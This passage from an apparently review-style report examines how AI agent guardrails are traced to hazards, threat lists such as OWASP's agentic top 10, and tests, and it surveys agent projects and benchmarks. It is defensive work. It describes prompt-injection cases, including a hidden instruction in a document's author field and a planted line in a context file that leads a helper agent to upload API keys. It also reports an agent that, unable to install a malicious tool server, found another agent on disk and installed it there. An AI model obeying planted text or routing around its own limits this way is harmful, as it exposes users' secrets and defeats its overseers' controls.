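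A file in the tool's code maps each principle to the code that enforces it, and an automatic test confirms that this code exists. If a programmer deletes or renames the function that holds back reports, the test fails. But the test would still pass if someone changed the function to approve every report, so the map does not replace a switch-off test. The map can also contain vague entries. For attacks through planted instructions, it lists the enforcement point only as "untrusted-input handling".

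Raeisdanaei and colleagues enforce links in a similar way. Their software stores losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as Python objects. In one of their examples, a component cannot start unless it has at least one responsibility from the hazard analysis. An orphaned control written this way would not run unless someone gave it an arbitrary responsibility.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether language models would arrive at the 29 principles by analysing the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight software principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini recovered 12 and three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor.

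The prompt in these runs already contained all 29 principles, which weakens this evidence. Most of the eight software principles told the model to list the hazard the scoring program looked for. The prompt can't explain everything, since analyses of a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system scored zero out of eight with the same principles in the prompt. In one run without the principles, the GPT-4o pair found six of the eight hazards, more than it found with them. Models can therefore find many of these hazards without the principles, but the perfect score does not measure how well the Claude models would do so.

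An exploratory run had suggested that coverage of the eight software principles jumped to 100% only with the fullest set of principles in the prompt. The jump disappeared when the test was repeated with fixed settings, and the empty prompt scored highest. Part of the problem is that the scoring program searches for keywords, and longer texts contain more of them. Expanding the tool's description from 227 to 490 words, without adding any components, raised the score from three to eight, so a team that measured its hazard list this way would reward people for writing more.

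The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses, such as ones with invented citations, and scored each response from 0 to 2. The clearest result was that adding the 21 writing principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. With a general list of principles for a helpful and honest assistant instead, the average was 1.05. Adding the eight software principles made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because a single request does not involve logs or exports. The researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and no practising safety engineer scored the responses. The experiment did not vary the map from principles to code, so it shows that specific instructions help but not whether trace links do.

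### Agents without a fixed list of functions

Hazard analysis is easy for a calendar agent with three tools but hard for a household robot. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARGOS* that traditional hazard analysis goes through a finite list of functions, while a robot that follows spoken instructions has an effectively infinite number of them. A general coding agent has the same problem. Khlaaf similarly argues that the risks of general-purpose models are intractable to evaluate unless somebody defines the conditions of use.

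Doshi and colleagues accept this objection and limit their method to agents with one task. This is a good reply for many commercial agents, but a narrow purpose does not guarantee narrow abilities. The calendar agent is meant to reschedule meetings, but its `send_email` tool might let it send the whole calendar to a stranger. An analysis should therefore start from what the tools can do rather than what the agent is for.

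Khlaaf suggests borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the calendar agent, those conditions might be that it handles one person's calendar and writes only to addresses inside the company. Code can enforce both. If someone later allows outside addresses, a link from the address check to the hazard analysis would show which conclusions no longer hold.

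Analysts can also apply STPA without a list of functions, because the method starts from losses and controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for the most advanced AI systems and identifies eight system-level hazards. However, the resulting constraints can be very general. One requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times, and it is hard to imagine a single test for that. Coding agents pose the same difficulty. "Run a command" is one control action that can be unsafe in four ways, but the harm depends on which command the agent runs, and the possible commands are endless.

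Chen and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem. Their system breaks an instruction into its elements, looks up the risky properties of each and uses a language model to suggest how those properties could combine. For "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it identified that an emergency stop to avoid the child could spill the soup on the child. It generated 365 hazards from 48 such scenarios. Developers of a coding agent could try the same with properties such as "irreversible", "shared with other people" and "uses live credentials". Twenty properties would make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Experts would still have to write the list of properties, and the method has been shown to work only for robots.

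For a general agent, developers can realistically aim for a short list of losses, such as deleted files, leaked secrets and unauthorised spending, each linked to a broad control such as a sandbox, restricted credentials or a spending limit. They can trace and test those links, but they can't do this for every command the agent might run.

### Who checks the hazards a model proposes

Estimates of how often language models get hazard analysis right vary widely. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas in which about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 proposed needed expert correction. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse an aircraft's braking system, and reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful.

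The second figure depends as much on the reviewers as on the model, because reviewers can easily approve a plausible scenario without checking that it applies to the system under review. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the STPA handbook, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data, and 22 of the loss scenarios concerned these. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although they were unrelated to the aircraft's brakes. Without them, the score would be 27 out of 50.

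Siddique is more worried about the hazards that are missing from a model's list. Someone who starts from that list may spend most of the time checking it, think in its categories and doubt any hazard that the model didn't mention. Siddique illustrates this with a person who would find 85% of the hazards alone and a model that finds 65%. The assumed penalties for narrower thinking, less time for searching, self-doubt and a shorter schedule multiply:

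0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086.

The reviewer therefore finds only 8.6% of what the model missed, and together they find 65% + 0.086 × 35% ≈ 68%, less than the person would have found alone. If the person makes a list first and the model then adds to it, together they find 90%.

Siddique chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them in real safety work. The 88% for people and a model who work separately and then combine their lists assumes three people, whereas the 68% assumes one, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. With one person, the same formula gives 84%. Still, writing the human list first takes little effort and is a sensible precaution even if the true penalties are much smaller.

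*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that imperfect models are still worth using. A model that finds few hazards can help if people tend to overlook those hazards, and a missed hazard can be a disaster, while a false alarm is usually a nuisance. The argument is convincing for a short list of candidate hazards, but reading 5,138 of them at one minute each would take 86 hours, and a tired reviewer will miss real hazards among the false ones.

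The reviewer also has to know the field. Hong and colleagues list the lack of expert judgement in their automated STPA as a limitation, and the missing dosage rules show what can be overlooked without it. For a medical agent, a pharmacist could write down the worst medication errors before seeing the model's list. A developer or a simple program could then reject proposed hazards that involve tools the agent doesn't have. The record should show whether a person, an incident or a model proposed each hazard, and who accepted it.

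Engineers can also test a software agent by causing the hazard in a copy of the system, which would be too dangerous with an aircraft. For the calendar agent, they could run the script that tries to email the appointment's title to Bob. The script can't rank hazards by severity, so a person still has to judge that a leaked medical appointment is worse than a late meeting notice.

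## Ready-made threat lists mapped to agent controls

A team has to do a separate hazard analysis for every agent it builds. Starting from a published list of threats takes much less work. The team decides which threats apply to its agent and writes down a control for each.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed over more than a year, and the review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list has these entries:

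| Entry | Threat | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent's credentials allow more than its task needs |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool or add-on is malicious or flawed |
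| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Malicious information stays in what the agent remembers |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody alters or fakes messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One failure sets off others |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent and approves something harmful |
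| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent keeps acting harmfully and nobody notices |

Each entry contains a description, common weaknesses, documented attacks and mitigations, according to the security vendor Fidelis Security. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises the ASI01 description as saying that agents often can't reliably separate instructions from data. One example is a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out internal data. The mitigations include treating all natural-language input as untrusted.

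OWASP calls the list a "clear starting point" and also publishes a longer catalogue of threats with example threat models. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* advises security teams to adapt the risks to their own scenarios. A team in a hurry could skip that step, but the value of the links between threats and controls depends on it.

### Singapore's risk register

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a more detailed scheme, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, build each risk from three parts:

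- The *element* is the source of the risk. It can be a component such as the model or its memory, a design choice such as access controls, or a capability such as running code.
- The *failure mode* is how things go wrong: the agent fails by itself, somebody manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
- The *hazard* is the resulting impact, such as a data breach. This is closer to what safety engineers call harm.

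Twenty elements and three failure modes give 60 combinations. Some make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by research or a real case. Their draft register has 46 risks. This filter makes the register easier to defend, but it leaves out accidents that haven't happened yet, which a method like STPA is meant to find.

The register links each risk to controls at three levels. A team must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. For a hypothetical agent that researches questions on the web, one complete chain is:

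| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Internet and search access |
| Failure mode | External manipulation |
| Hazard | Any of the nine categories of impact |
| Risk | RISK-034: malicious websites plant instructions for the agent |
| Rating | Impact 4 out of 5, likelihood 5 out of 5 |
| Level 0 controls | A filter that detects planted instructions; a structured search service instead of copying text from web pages |
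| Level 1 control | Escape filtering, which neutralises special characters before web text enters the prompt |

The chain ends at the controls because the register has no column for tests. A team that adopts the register still has to write a test for each control.

The company sets a minimum for impact and for likelihood, and a risk that falls below either one needs no explicit mitigation. For the research agent, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves ten of 38 applicable risks, with 17 controls. For a hypothetical coding agent with a lower minimum for likelihood, 25 of 48 applicable risks remain.

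The ratings can hide the controls that keep a risk low. The research agent's risk of using a compromised model has a high enough impact, at 3, but is excluded because its likelihood is only 1. That likelihood is low because the agent uses models from trusted providers, which is itself the first Level 0 control for the risk. An engineer who later looked for the reason to avoid a cheap, unknown model would not find it among the relevant risks. The team should rate likelihood as if the control were absent, or name the control as the reason for excluding the risk.

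Requiring both minimums also means that rare disasters can go without controls. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no controls, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. In avionics, by contrast, the software level depends only on how severe the worst effect is.

The research example also contains broken links. The main text of the December 2025 version lists the ten relevant risks by number, but only three of the numbers are right. Two don't exist, because the register ends at 46. The appendix rates another two as not relevant, and the other three belong to capabilities that the agent doesn't have, such as controlling a computer's mouse and keyboard. Somebody probably renumbered the register after writing the example. A script like Panda's would have caught the two nonexistent numbers, but the other five wrong links lead to real entries, so only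 a reader would notice them.

### Mapping the OWASP list to a coding agent

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* goes further by tracing threats to controls and then to tests. William Gore, its author, assumes a developer with no security training whose coding agent is allowed to do anything on the developer's computer. In this scenario, attacks come from web pages, repository files and skills, which are add-on instructions that an agent can install.

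Gore matched the first five OWASP entries to four kinds of control and wrote 23 tests, each labelled with the entries it covers. One test for goal hijack hides an instruction in the author field of a Word document. A pass scored 1, a mixed result 0.5 and a failure 0. Gore first tested Claude Code and Codex with and without the controls, then built the successful controls into a custom harness based on the open-source agent Pi.

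| Control | Tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after | Custom harness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 9 | 67%, 67% | 61%, 61% | 38%, 44% (filter not installed) |
| Skill scanner | 6 | 58%, 100% | 17%, 75% | 58%, 100% |
| Tool restriction | 2 | 50%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 100% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58%, 100% | 50%, 83% | 67%, 100% |
| All tests | 23 | 61%, 87% | 46%, 70% | 52%, 78% |

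The tool restriction, meant to stop the agent from deleting files, improved the score on Claude Code but made no difference on Codex, which has a different permission mechanism. Mapping "tool restriction" to ASI02 would not show this difference. A generic mapping can therefore suggest a control, but each team still has to test it on its own agent.

Gore dropped the content filter because it reacted in only one of its nine tests and mistook the skill scanner for an attack, which broke the scanning process. These are good reasons, and anyone who wants to add a filter later can check whether a newer product has the same problems.

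The custom harness's "adjusted" score of 100% leaves out the dropped filter's nine tests, eight of which cover goal hijack (ASI01), the first threat on the list. With those tests included, the score is 78%. The mapping doesn't show this weakness because ASI01 is still linked to the skill scanner, which checks skills before the agent installs them but does nothing about an instruction hidden in a PDF. The mapping also still lists the filter under ASI01 and ASI04, so those two links are out of date for the finished harness.

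### Exclusions with reasons

Gore put the other five entries out of scope and gave a reason for each:

| Entry | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| ASI06: memory poisoning | The agent has no long-term memory store |
| ASI07: communication between agents | There is only one agent |
| ASI08: cascading failures | The threat assumes an earlier compromise, and the usual controls don't suit a local coding agent |
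| ASI09: exploiting human trust | One researcher can't reliably simulate being deceived by the agent |
| ASI10: rogue agents | The threat needs an agent that operates undetected across a wider environment |

If these cells were blank, a reader couldn't tell whether Gore had considered the threats or forgotten them. A written reason also shows when the exclusion ends. For example, ASI06 is back in scope if someone adds a memory store to the agent.

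The stated reason for excluding ASI07, that there was only one agent, turned out to be wrong during the study. In one test, Gore asked the unprotected Pi agent to install a malicious tool server. Pi can't install such servers, so it searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. The computer therefore had at least two agents. They exchanged no messages, so this may not count as ASI07, but readers can spot the contradiction only because the reason for the exclusion is on record.

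Gore excluded ASI09 for lack of a way to test it, despite considering it relevant, whereas the other four threats were excluded because they supposedly didn't apply. A product team should distinguish between these two reasons. A threat that doesn't apply can be closed until the system changes, but one that applies and hasn't been dealt with is still an open hazard, like H73 in the Nimrod safety case.

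### Turning a threat into a rule

Two papers propose more formal links. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, turn each finding *f* from a threat model into four things:

Γ(*f*) = (*m*, *p*, *g*, *e*)

Here *m* is the type of mitigation, *p* is the minimum security profile (from Low to Very High), *g* is a check that runs before the action, and *e* is the evidence the system must record, whether or not it allows the action. If the finding is that an agent could run unexpected code, *m* is a sandbox, *p* is High or Very High, *g* refuses the command or asks for approval, and *e* includes the command, the user, the sandbox and any approval.

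The evidence requirement is a useful addition to a trace table because it lets a maintainer see how often a check ran and what it decided, as well as why it exists.

The algebra also defines what happens when two policies apply at once, for example when one agent hands a task to another. The combined policy takes the stricter profile and, for the other main parts:

- tools = *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂, so the agent may use only tools that both policies allow;
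- budget = min(*B*₁, *B*₂);
- approval = *h*₁ ∨ *h*₂, so a person must approve the action if either policy requires it;
- evidence = *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂, so the system records everything that either policy requires.

Suppose a planning agent is allowed to search and write files, and it delegates a task to a worker agent that is also allowed to send email. For that task, the worker can search and write files but can't send email. Combining policies this way never removes a restriction, so the planner can't get around its own limits by delegating.

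This should make guardrails easier to review. A team could remove one finding, recombine the rest and see which restrictions disappear. However, the repair procedure that Tripathi and colleagues describe only adds rules. After a failed test, it adds repairs to the existing policies and new tests to the existing tests. Without a step for removing rules, the policies would keep growing, as the instruction files did in Chakrabarti's study.

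Their coverage score is also generous, because a finding counts as mapped if some control enforces, monitors *or* records the relevant behaviour. Logging each duplicate refund would therefore count as covering that hazard, even though it prevents none of them. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not prove security.

They tested the system on 1,936 actions, 842 of them unsafe. It blocked, restricted or referred 94.8% of the unsafe actions, compared with 67.1% for a simpler system of user roles and permitted tools. It also interfered with more safe actions (4.2% against 2.1%), and agents completed slightly fewer tasks (86.9% against 90.7%). The comparison favours the algebra, because an action counted as unsafe if it broke one of the algebra's own conditions, and the simpler system had no rules for some of these. The other 44 unsafe actions got through mainly because of incorrect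 or missing facts, such as a mislabelled document or an incomplete description of a tool. The calendar agent's check has the same weakness, since it depends on correct privacy labels.

### Koch's control record

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, starts from the broad aims in standards and company policies. Koch rewrites each aim as a record with seven fields. For the shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above $50, the record might be:

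| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The refund agent |
| Action | Issue a refund |
| Resource affected | The shop's money |
| Condition | The amount is above $50 |
| Decision | Refer to a person |
| Evidence | The approver's name, the time and the amount |
| Owner | The payments manager |

Koch's record has a field for the rule's owner, which most trace tables lack, and it would tell anyone who wants to change the rule whom to ask. But the record has no field for the hazard, or even for the aim that the rule came from. It also has no separate field for a test. Koch's examples of evidence are mostly logs and approvals, which show that a control ran but not that it would stop the harm. A team that used this record for traceability would have to add fields for the hazard and the test.

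Koch also offers a way to decide whether a runtime guardrail is the right kind of control. The best candidates meet six criteria:

- somebody has to prevent the harm before the action happens;
- the necessary facts are available by then;
- the rule is precise;
- applying it takes little judgement;
- a mistake would be hard to undo;
- the log can show clearly what the control did.

For an agent that buys supplies, a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 meets these criteria well. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly meets them poorly, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review. This would stop a team from linking "unfair treatment of suppliers" to a runtime filter that can't detect it and counting the hazard as covered.

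### What a generic link is worth

The refund agent shows what happens if a team skips its own hazard analysis and links its controls straight to the OWASP list.

| Control | Link to the shop's own hazards | Link to the OWASP list |
|---|---|---|
| G1: the account must match | H1: refund to the wrong account | ASI02: tool misuse |
| G2: approval above $50 | H2: refund over the limit | ASI02: tool misuse |
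| G3: privacy filter | H3: leak of another customer's data | ASI02: tool misuse |
| G4: injection classifier | H4: planted text triggers a refund | ASI01: goal hijack |
| G5: old keyword list | none | ASI01: goal hijack |
| G6: sandbox for a removed tool | none | ASI05: unexpected code execution |
| none | H5: the same order refunded twice | ASI02: tool misuse |

When the table uses the shop's own hazards, it shows two controls with no hazard, G5 and G6, and one hazard with no control, the duplicate refund. Using the OWASP entries instead hides all three gaps. G5 and G6 each match an entry, although G5 is still unexplained and G6 still belongs to a removed tool. The duplicate refund falls under ASI02, which looks covered because it has three controls, but none of them stops a duplicate refund.

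This happens because the entries are broad. According to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, tool misuse covers harm from planted instructions, misaligned models, unsafe delegation and ambiguous requests. Almost any check on a tool call would help with one of these, so linking a control to ASI02 is easy but barely helps a maintainer decide whether to delete that control.

The list is more useful for finding missing hazards. None of the shop's five hazards covers a manager who approves a refund because the agent's summary is misleading, but someone reading ASI09 would think of it. A team that knows its product well may know little about attacks on agents, and reading ten entries takes far less time than sorting through 5,138 generated requirements.

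A shared list also lets a company compare its systems. A company with 30 agents could check which of them have no tested control for ASI03, which it couldn't do if each agent had its own hazard list. The comparison would be rough, since one team's control for an entry may be much stronger than another's.

A team can get most of both benefits by linking each control to a specific hazard, and each hazard to an OWASP entry. G2 would then trace to "refund over the limit" and from there to ASI02. Anyone thinking of removing G2 would look at the hazard, and anyone comparing agents would look at the OWASP entry. G5 would still be an orphan, because nobody could name a specific hazard for it. This adds one column, which should take about a minute per row to fill in.

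These schemes are mostly proposals, with little evidence about how well they work. Khoo and colleagues report no empirical evaluation yet, and Koch describes a method without testing it on a working agent. Gore's tests are deliberately simple and ran on one computer, and Tripathi and colleagues used their own test cases. None of these studies compares teams with and without a threat list, or tracks incidents among agents in use. A large company could make that comparison by giving the OWASP list to half of its agent teams and asking the other half to spend the same time listing hazards themselves. The same testers would then attack both sets of agents and give them ordinary tasks that could go wrong by accident.

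## What surveys of agent projects and benchmarks find

A trial like that would need a baseline, and several research groups have surveyed what agent developers already do. Most of the projects they examined have guardrails, but far fewer test whether the guardrails work. Nobody has counted how many guardrails lack a recorded reason.

### Guardrails and tests in 157 projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of guardrails, covering 157 open-source agents on GitHub. Its searches returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), a connection to a language model, a runnable or installable program, and at least one way for the model to act, such as running commands or controlling a browser. Nearly half of the projects are coding agents.

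For each project, the researchers recorded four layers:

- *execution surfaces*, the routes by which the agent can act;
- *safeguards*, the controls on those routes;
- *testing artifacts*, which include ordinary tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks;
- *risk scenarios*, the paths by which untrusted text or the agent's own behaviour could reach something sensitive.

A safeguard counted if a reviewer could point to it in the code, settings or documentation, so a sandbox setting counted even if nobody had shown that the sandbox worked.

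By this standard, at least 143 of the projects (91%) had an approval or authorisation control. The category is broad, covering access keys for a program's interface as well as prompts that ask the user before a command runs. Tests were less common:

| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
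| Prompt-injection or adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

At least 48 projects have an approval control but no security test, because 143 have an approval control and only 95 have a security test. Some of the 48 may check the control in a conventional test. But many of the 95 may have security tests for something else, such as whether a browser agent can open a forbidden site, so the number of projects with an untested approval control could easily be higher than 48.

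The 5.1% figure is the most worrying. An approval prompt that works when a careless agent tries to delete a folder may still fail when planted text gets the agent to describe the deletion as routine cleaning. Only an adversarial test would reveal this failure, and almost no project has one.

### Controls on one route but not another

A coding agent might ask its user before deleting a file with a shell command, then delete the same file through a plugin without asking. Dai and colleagues call this problem "inconsistent control across overlapping action paths". They found that 152 of the 157 projects offer several routes to similar powers, but this figure counts projects where the problem could occur, not those where reviewers confirmed it.

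They also looked for projects that have a risky route but lack the most direct control for it:

| Route | Projects with the route | Direct control | Projects without the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored credentials | 155 | Hiding or redacting secrets | 56 (36%) |
| Network and outside services | 156 | Permission rules | 54 (35%) |
| Commands | 148 | Sandbox | 45 (30%) |
| Files | 153 | Sandbox | 46 (30%) |
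| Plugins | 144 | A list of permitted plugins or tools | 39 (27%) |
| Browser sessions | 119 | Limits on sites and data | 32 (27%) |

In one of these projects, anyone who can reach an unprotected interface can run commands on the host computer, and the reviewers found no sandbox.

The table probably understates how uneven coverage is, because it seems to count whether a project has a control anywhere, not whether the control covers each route. For every route where Dai and colleagues report approval controls, 92% to 94% of projects have them, although approving a network request and approving a new plugin are quite different engineering tasks. One would expect such similar figures if a single approval check counted for every route. A project that asks for approval before shell commands but not before plugin calls would then have no gap in the table.

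Dai and colleagues recommend defining controls by the action or asset they protect rather than by the interface. A team could test its controls with a grid that pairs each protected action with each route to it. Six actions and five routes, for example, would give 30 attempts to script. Any attempt that succeeds without the required approval is a gap. The grid would reveal second routes to the same harm, which a trace table can miss.

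### A chain from planted text to stolen keys

The reviewers identified a path from untrusted text to a sensitive action in 45 of the projects. Of these projects, 39 had an approval control, 27 had permission rules and 25 had some protection for secrets. Dai and colleagues want every such path to be documented with its trigger, the protected asset, the required control and a regression check, which is a test that developers rerun after each change.

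One of their examples is a project in which a coding agent passes context files to helper agents. Suppose an outsider adds a line to one of these files telling the reader to upload the project's settings to a web address "for validation". The helper reads the file, treats the line as part of its task and runs a command that sends the settings, including the keys to a paid service, to the outsider. The record for this chain might be:

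| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An instruction that an outsider planted in a context file |
| Protected asset | The keys in the project's settings |
| Required control | The harness keeps keys out of the agent's reach and asks the user before sending any file outside the project, on every route |
| Regression check | A scripted model obeys the planted line and tries to upload a fake key by command, plugin and browser; the check passes only if no key arrives |

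The project is one of the few with tests in this area. According to Dai and colleagues, its tests check that a fixed header comes first in the helper's prompt, that the parts of the prompt stay in order, and that the program rejects suspicious file paths and unknown helper roles. These tests are sensible, but none would catch the planted line, because it is in a permitted file with an ordinary name. The regression check instead tests what happens to the key.

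Dai and colleagues add that the check should fail when somebody removes the control, which the switch-off test also requires. The record then contains everything a trace table needs except the harm, which here is a stranger spending the company's money.

### Whether the tests would notice a broken guardrail

Having a test doesn't guarantee that it catches faults. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how well the tests of ten widely used open-source agents do so. They introduced small faults into the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that decides whether to carry out a tool call, and reran each project's own tests. On average the tests caught 33.6% of the faults, from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting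 the fault.

The gap between projects seems to be partly due to their test infrastructure. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model, the network and the tools, so a new test could easily simulate an unusual reply. OpenClaw's developers also had many stand-ins but organised them less systematically, and its tests caught 53%.

Few of the decision points in this code are guardrails. In a random sample of 700, Xiong and colleagues classified 30 as policy guards, which check an action against a rule. The projects' tests exercised every outcome for half of these guards, compared with about a quarter of all decision points. Because the sample included only 30 guards, the true share of fully tested guards could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

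Guards may do relatively well because they are easy to test. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because a developer can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny". Such a test shows that the harness blocks an action when the policy returns "deny", but not that the real policy would return "deny" when it should. If someone mistyped the refund agent's approval limit as $5,000 instead of $50, this test would still pass.

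*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) is a much smaller source that supports the same conclusion. It lists 30 decisions behind a desktop harness called Crewroom, each with a rule, the cases that break it, a test and a tag for the strength of the evidence. Nine of the decisions concern permissions and containment. The core rule had a passing test for three of these nine, compared with 19 of the other 21. The permission rules that Joshi marks as unresolved or false include hiding login details from every tool and approving a shell command only when the harness has read it exactly.

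This is one developer's assessment of one program, so we can't generalize the numbers to other agents. But the same shell command can be written in many ways, as the gap in the reset guard showed, so it makes sense that rules about shell commands are harder to test than rules about the order of messages on a screen.

Some guardrails exist only as instructions in a prompt, and developers rarely test prompts. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Tools and workflows took up more than 70% of the testing effort, while prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. A developer who relies on a prompt instruction such as "never send customer data to outside addresses" therefore probably has no test that would fail if a new model began to ignore it.

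### Benchmarks without requirements

Developers who lack tests of their own might turn to a published safety benchmark. Hundreds of ready-made cases sound like a quick way to fill the test column of a trace table, but most benchmarks do not state what an agent must do to be safe. Hong and colleagues, whose experiments with enforceable rules came up earlier, also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety:

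| What the benchmark gives the agent | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 49 (61%) | The agent should refuse to forge a passport, but nobody has told it that safety comes before obedience |
| Vague goals | 19 (24%) | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" |
| Verifiable rules | 7 (9%) | Before using certain marked tools, the agent must list the details and get the user's explicit confirmation |
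| Unclear | 5 (6%) | |

Of the seven benchmarks with verifiable rules, two state them only for individual tasks and five state them for the whole agent. Those five are among the 25 benchmarks for single-domain agents, and the other 20 have no agent-wide rules.

The passport case shows why a missing requirement weakens a trace link. Refusal is the right answer, but it would satisfy a requirement to refuse illegal requests, to refuse to create identity documents, or to refuse anything that mentions a passport. These requirements address different hazards and would lead to different responses to a customer who has lost a passport and wants help with the replacement form. An engineer who links the test to "the agent helps somebody commit fraud" is guessing which requirement the designers had in mind, and the agent may have passed only because it refuses anything that mentions a passport.

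With enough cases, an engineer might work out the rule from the expected answers. Hong and colleagues tried this for benchmarks without rules and gave up because the answers often conflicted. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that handle sales records, one task asks whether a lead should count as qualified "considering recent discussions", and the agent is expected to refuse on privacy grounds. Another asks almost the same question "after assessing recent discussions", and the agent is expected to answer. No single requirement fits both, so if a new privacy filter fails one of these tasks, nobody can tell whether the filter or the benchmark is wrong.

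Benchmark scores can mislead in other ways too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks and found that on one of them, a baseline that always answers "unsafe" beat five of the tested models. Model rankings also differed between benchmarks. A high score on such a test is poor evidence that a particular guardrail prevents a particular harm.

Benchmarks without rules can still supply test cases. A team can write its own requirement and pick the cases that clearly fall under it. Testing a general assistant's common sense may also be reasonable, since nobody can write a rule for every request. Hong and colleagues object that common sense varies between benchmarks. One requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing is appropriate in the situation.

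Newer benchmarks may do better. The review stopped in March 2026, and *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), published in May, scores each run against specified limits on tools, resources and information flow. It multiplies that score by the score for completing tasks, so an agent can't make up for violations by finishing more work. A team could link each limit to a hazard.

Benchmarks also cover topics unevenly. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to sort 103 agent benchmarks of all kinds and flagged eight for authorisation, 11 for consequential actions and three for the security of an agent's memory. Keyword sorting misses some benchmarks, but a team looking for a ready-made test of an approval gate would probably have few to choose from.

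### Required controls and audit records

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a standard record of what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents of three types: coding agents, agents that look up documents before answering, and systems of several cooperating agents. A set of rules maps risky entries to kinds of control. For example, an agent that acts with little supervision and has powerful tools needs restricted permissions, human approval, an emergency stop and logs that nobody can alter without detection.

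The rules mapped an average of 2.8 kinds of control to each multi-agent system and 1.7 to each coding agent. These are the controls an agent should have given its risks, so multi-agent systems need more kinds of control on average but are not necessarily better protected.

Auditability is a separate score out of 100, based on what the agent logs, how long it keeps the logs, whether anyone could alter them, and whether the project tracks changes to prompts and tools. Coding agents had the highest average, 34.6, and document-lookup agents the lowest, 21.0. The ranking means little because there were only 13 agents in three groups, so one unusual agent could change an average substantially. The low scores overall are more informative, since even the best group averaged only about a third of the available points. Poor auditability also makes guardrails harder to review.

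A team could compare the controls these rules require with the controls the agent has. A missing control points to an uncovered hazard. A control that no rule requires might be an orphan, but the rules are so broad that most leftover guardrails would match at least one of them, just as the old keyword list matched an OWASP entry.

### What repositories leave out

A repository's code can show that a guardrail exists, but not that it works. Naik and colleagues rate agents on a scheme with seven levels above zero, and they therefore require evidence from actual runs for any rating above the second of those levels.

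Surveys can also miss existing guardrails. Naik and colleagues had language models rate 30 agents from selected files. They could not settle on a level for 12 of the agents because the models had not seen the necessary files. When new judges rated the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of files changed. In the survey of 157 projects, people checked evidence that automated searches and language models had helped to find, but the researchers did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. That survey may therefore have counted some controls as missing because nobody found them.

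Popular projects may not be typical either. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a study of how developers govern coding agents, reports that the usual threshold of 100 stars would have kept only 2,807 of its 116,211 repositories. Less popular projects may well have fewer controls and tests, though nobody has checked this for the agents themselves.

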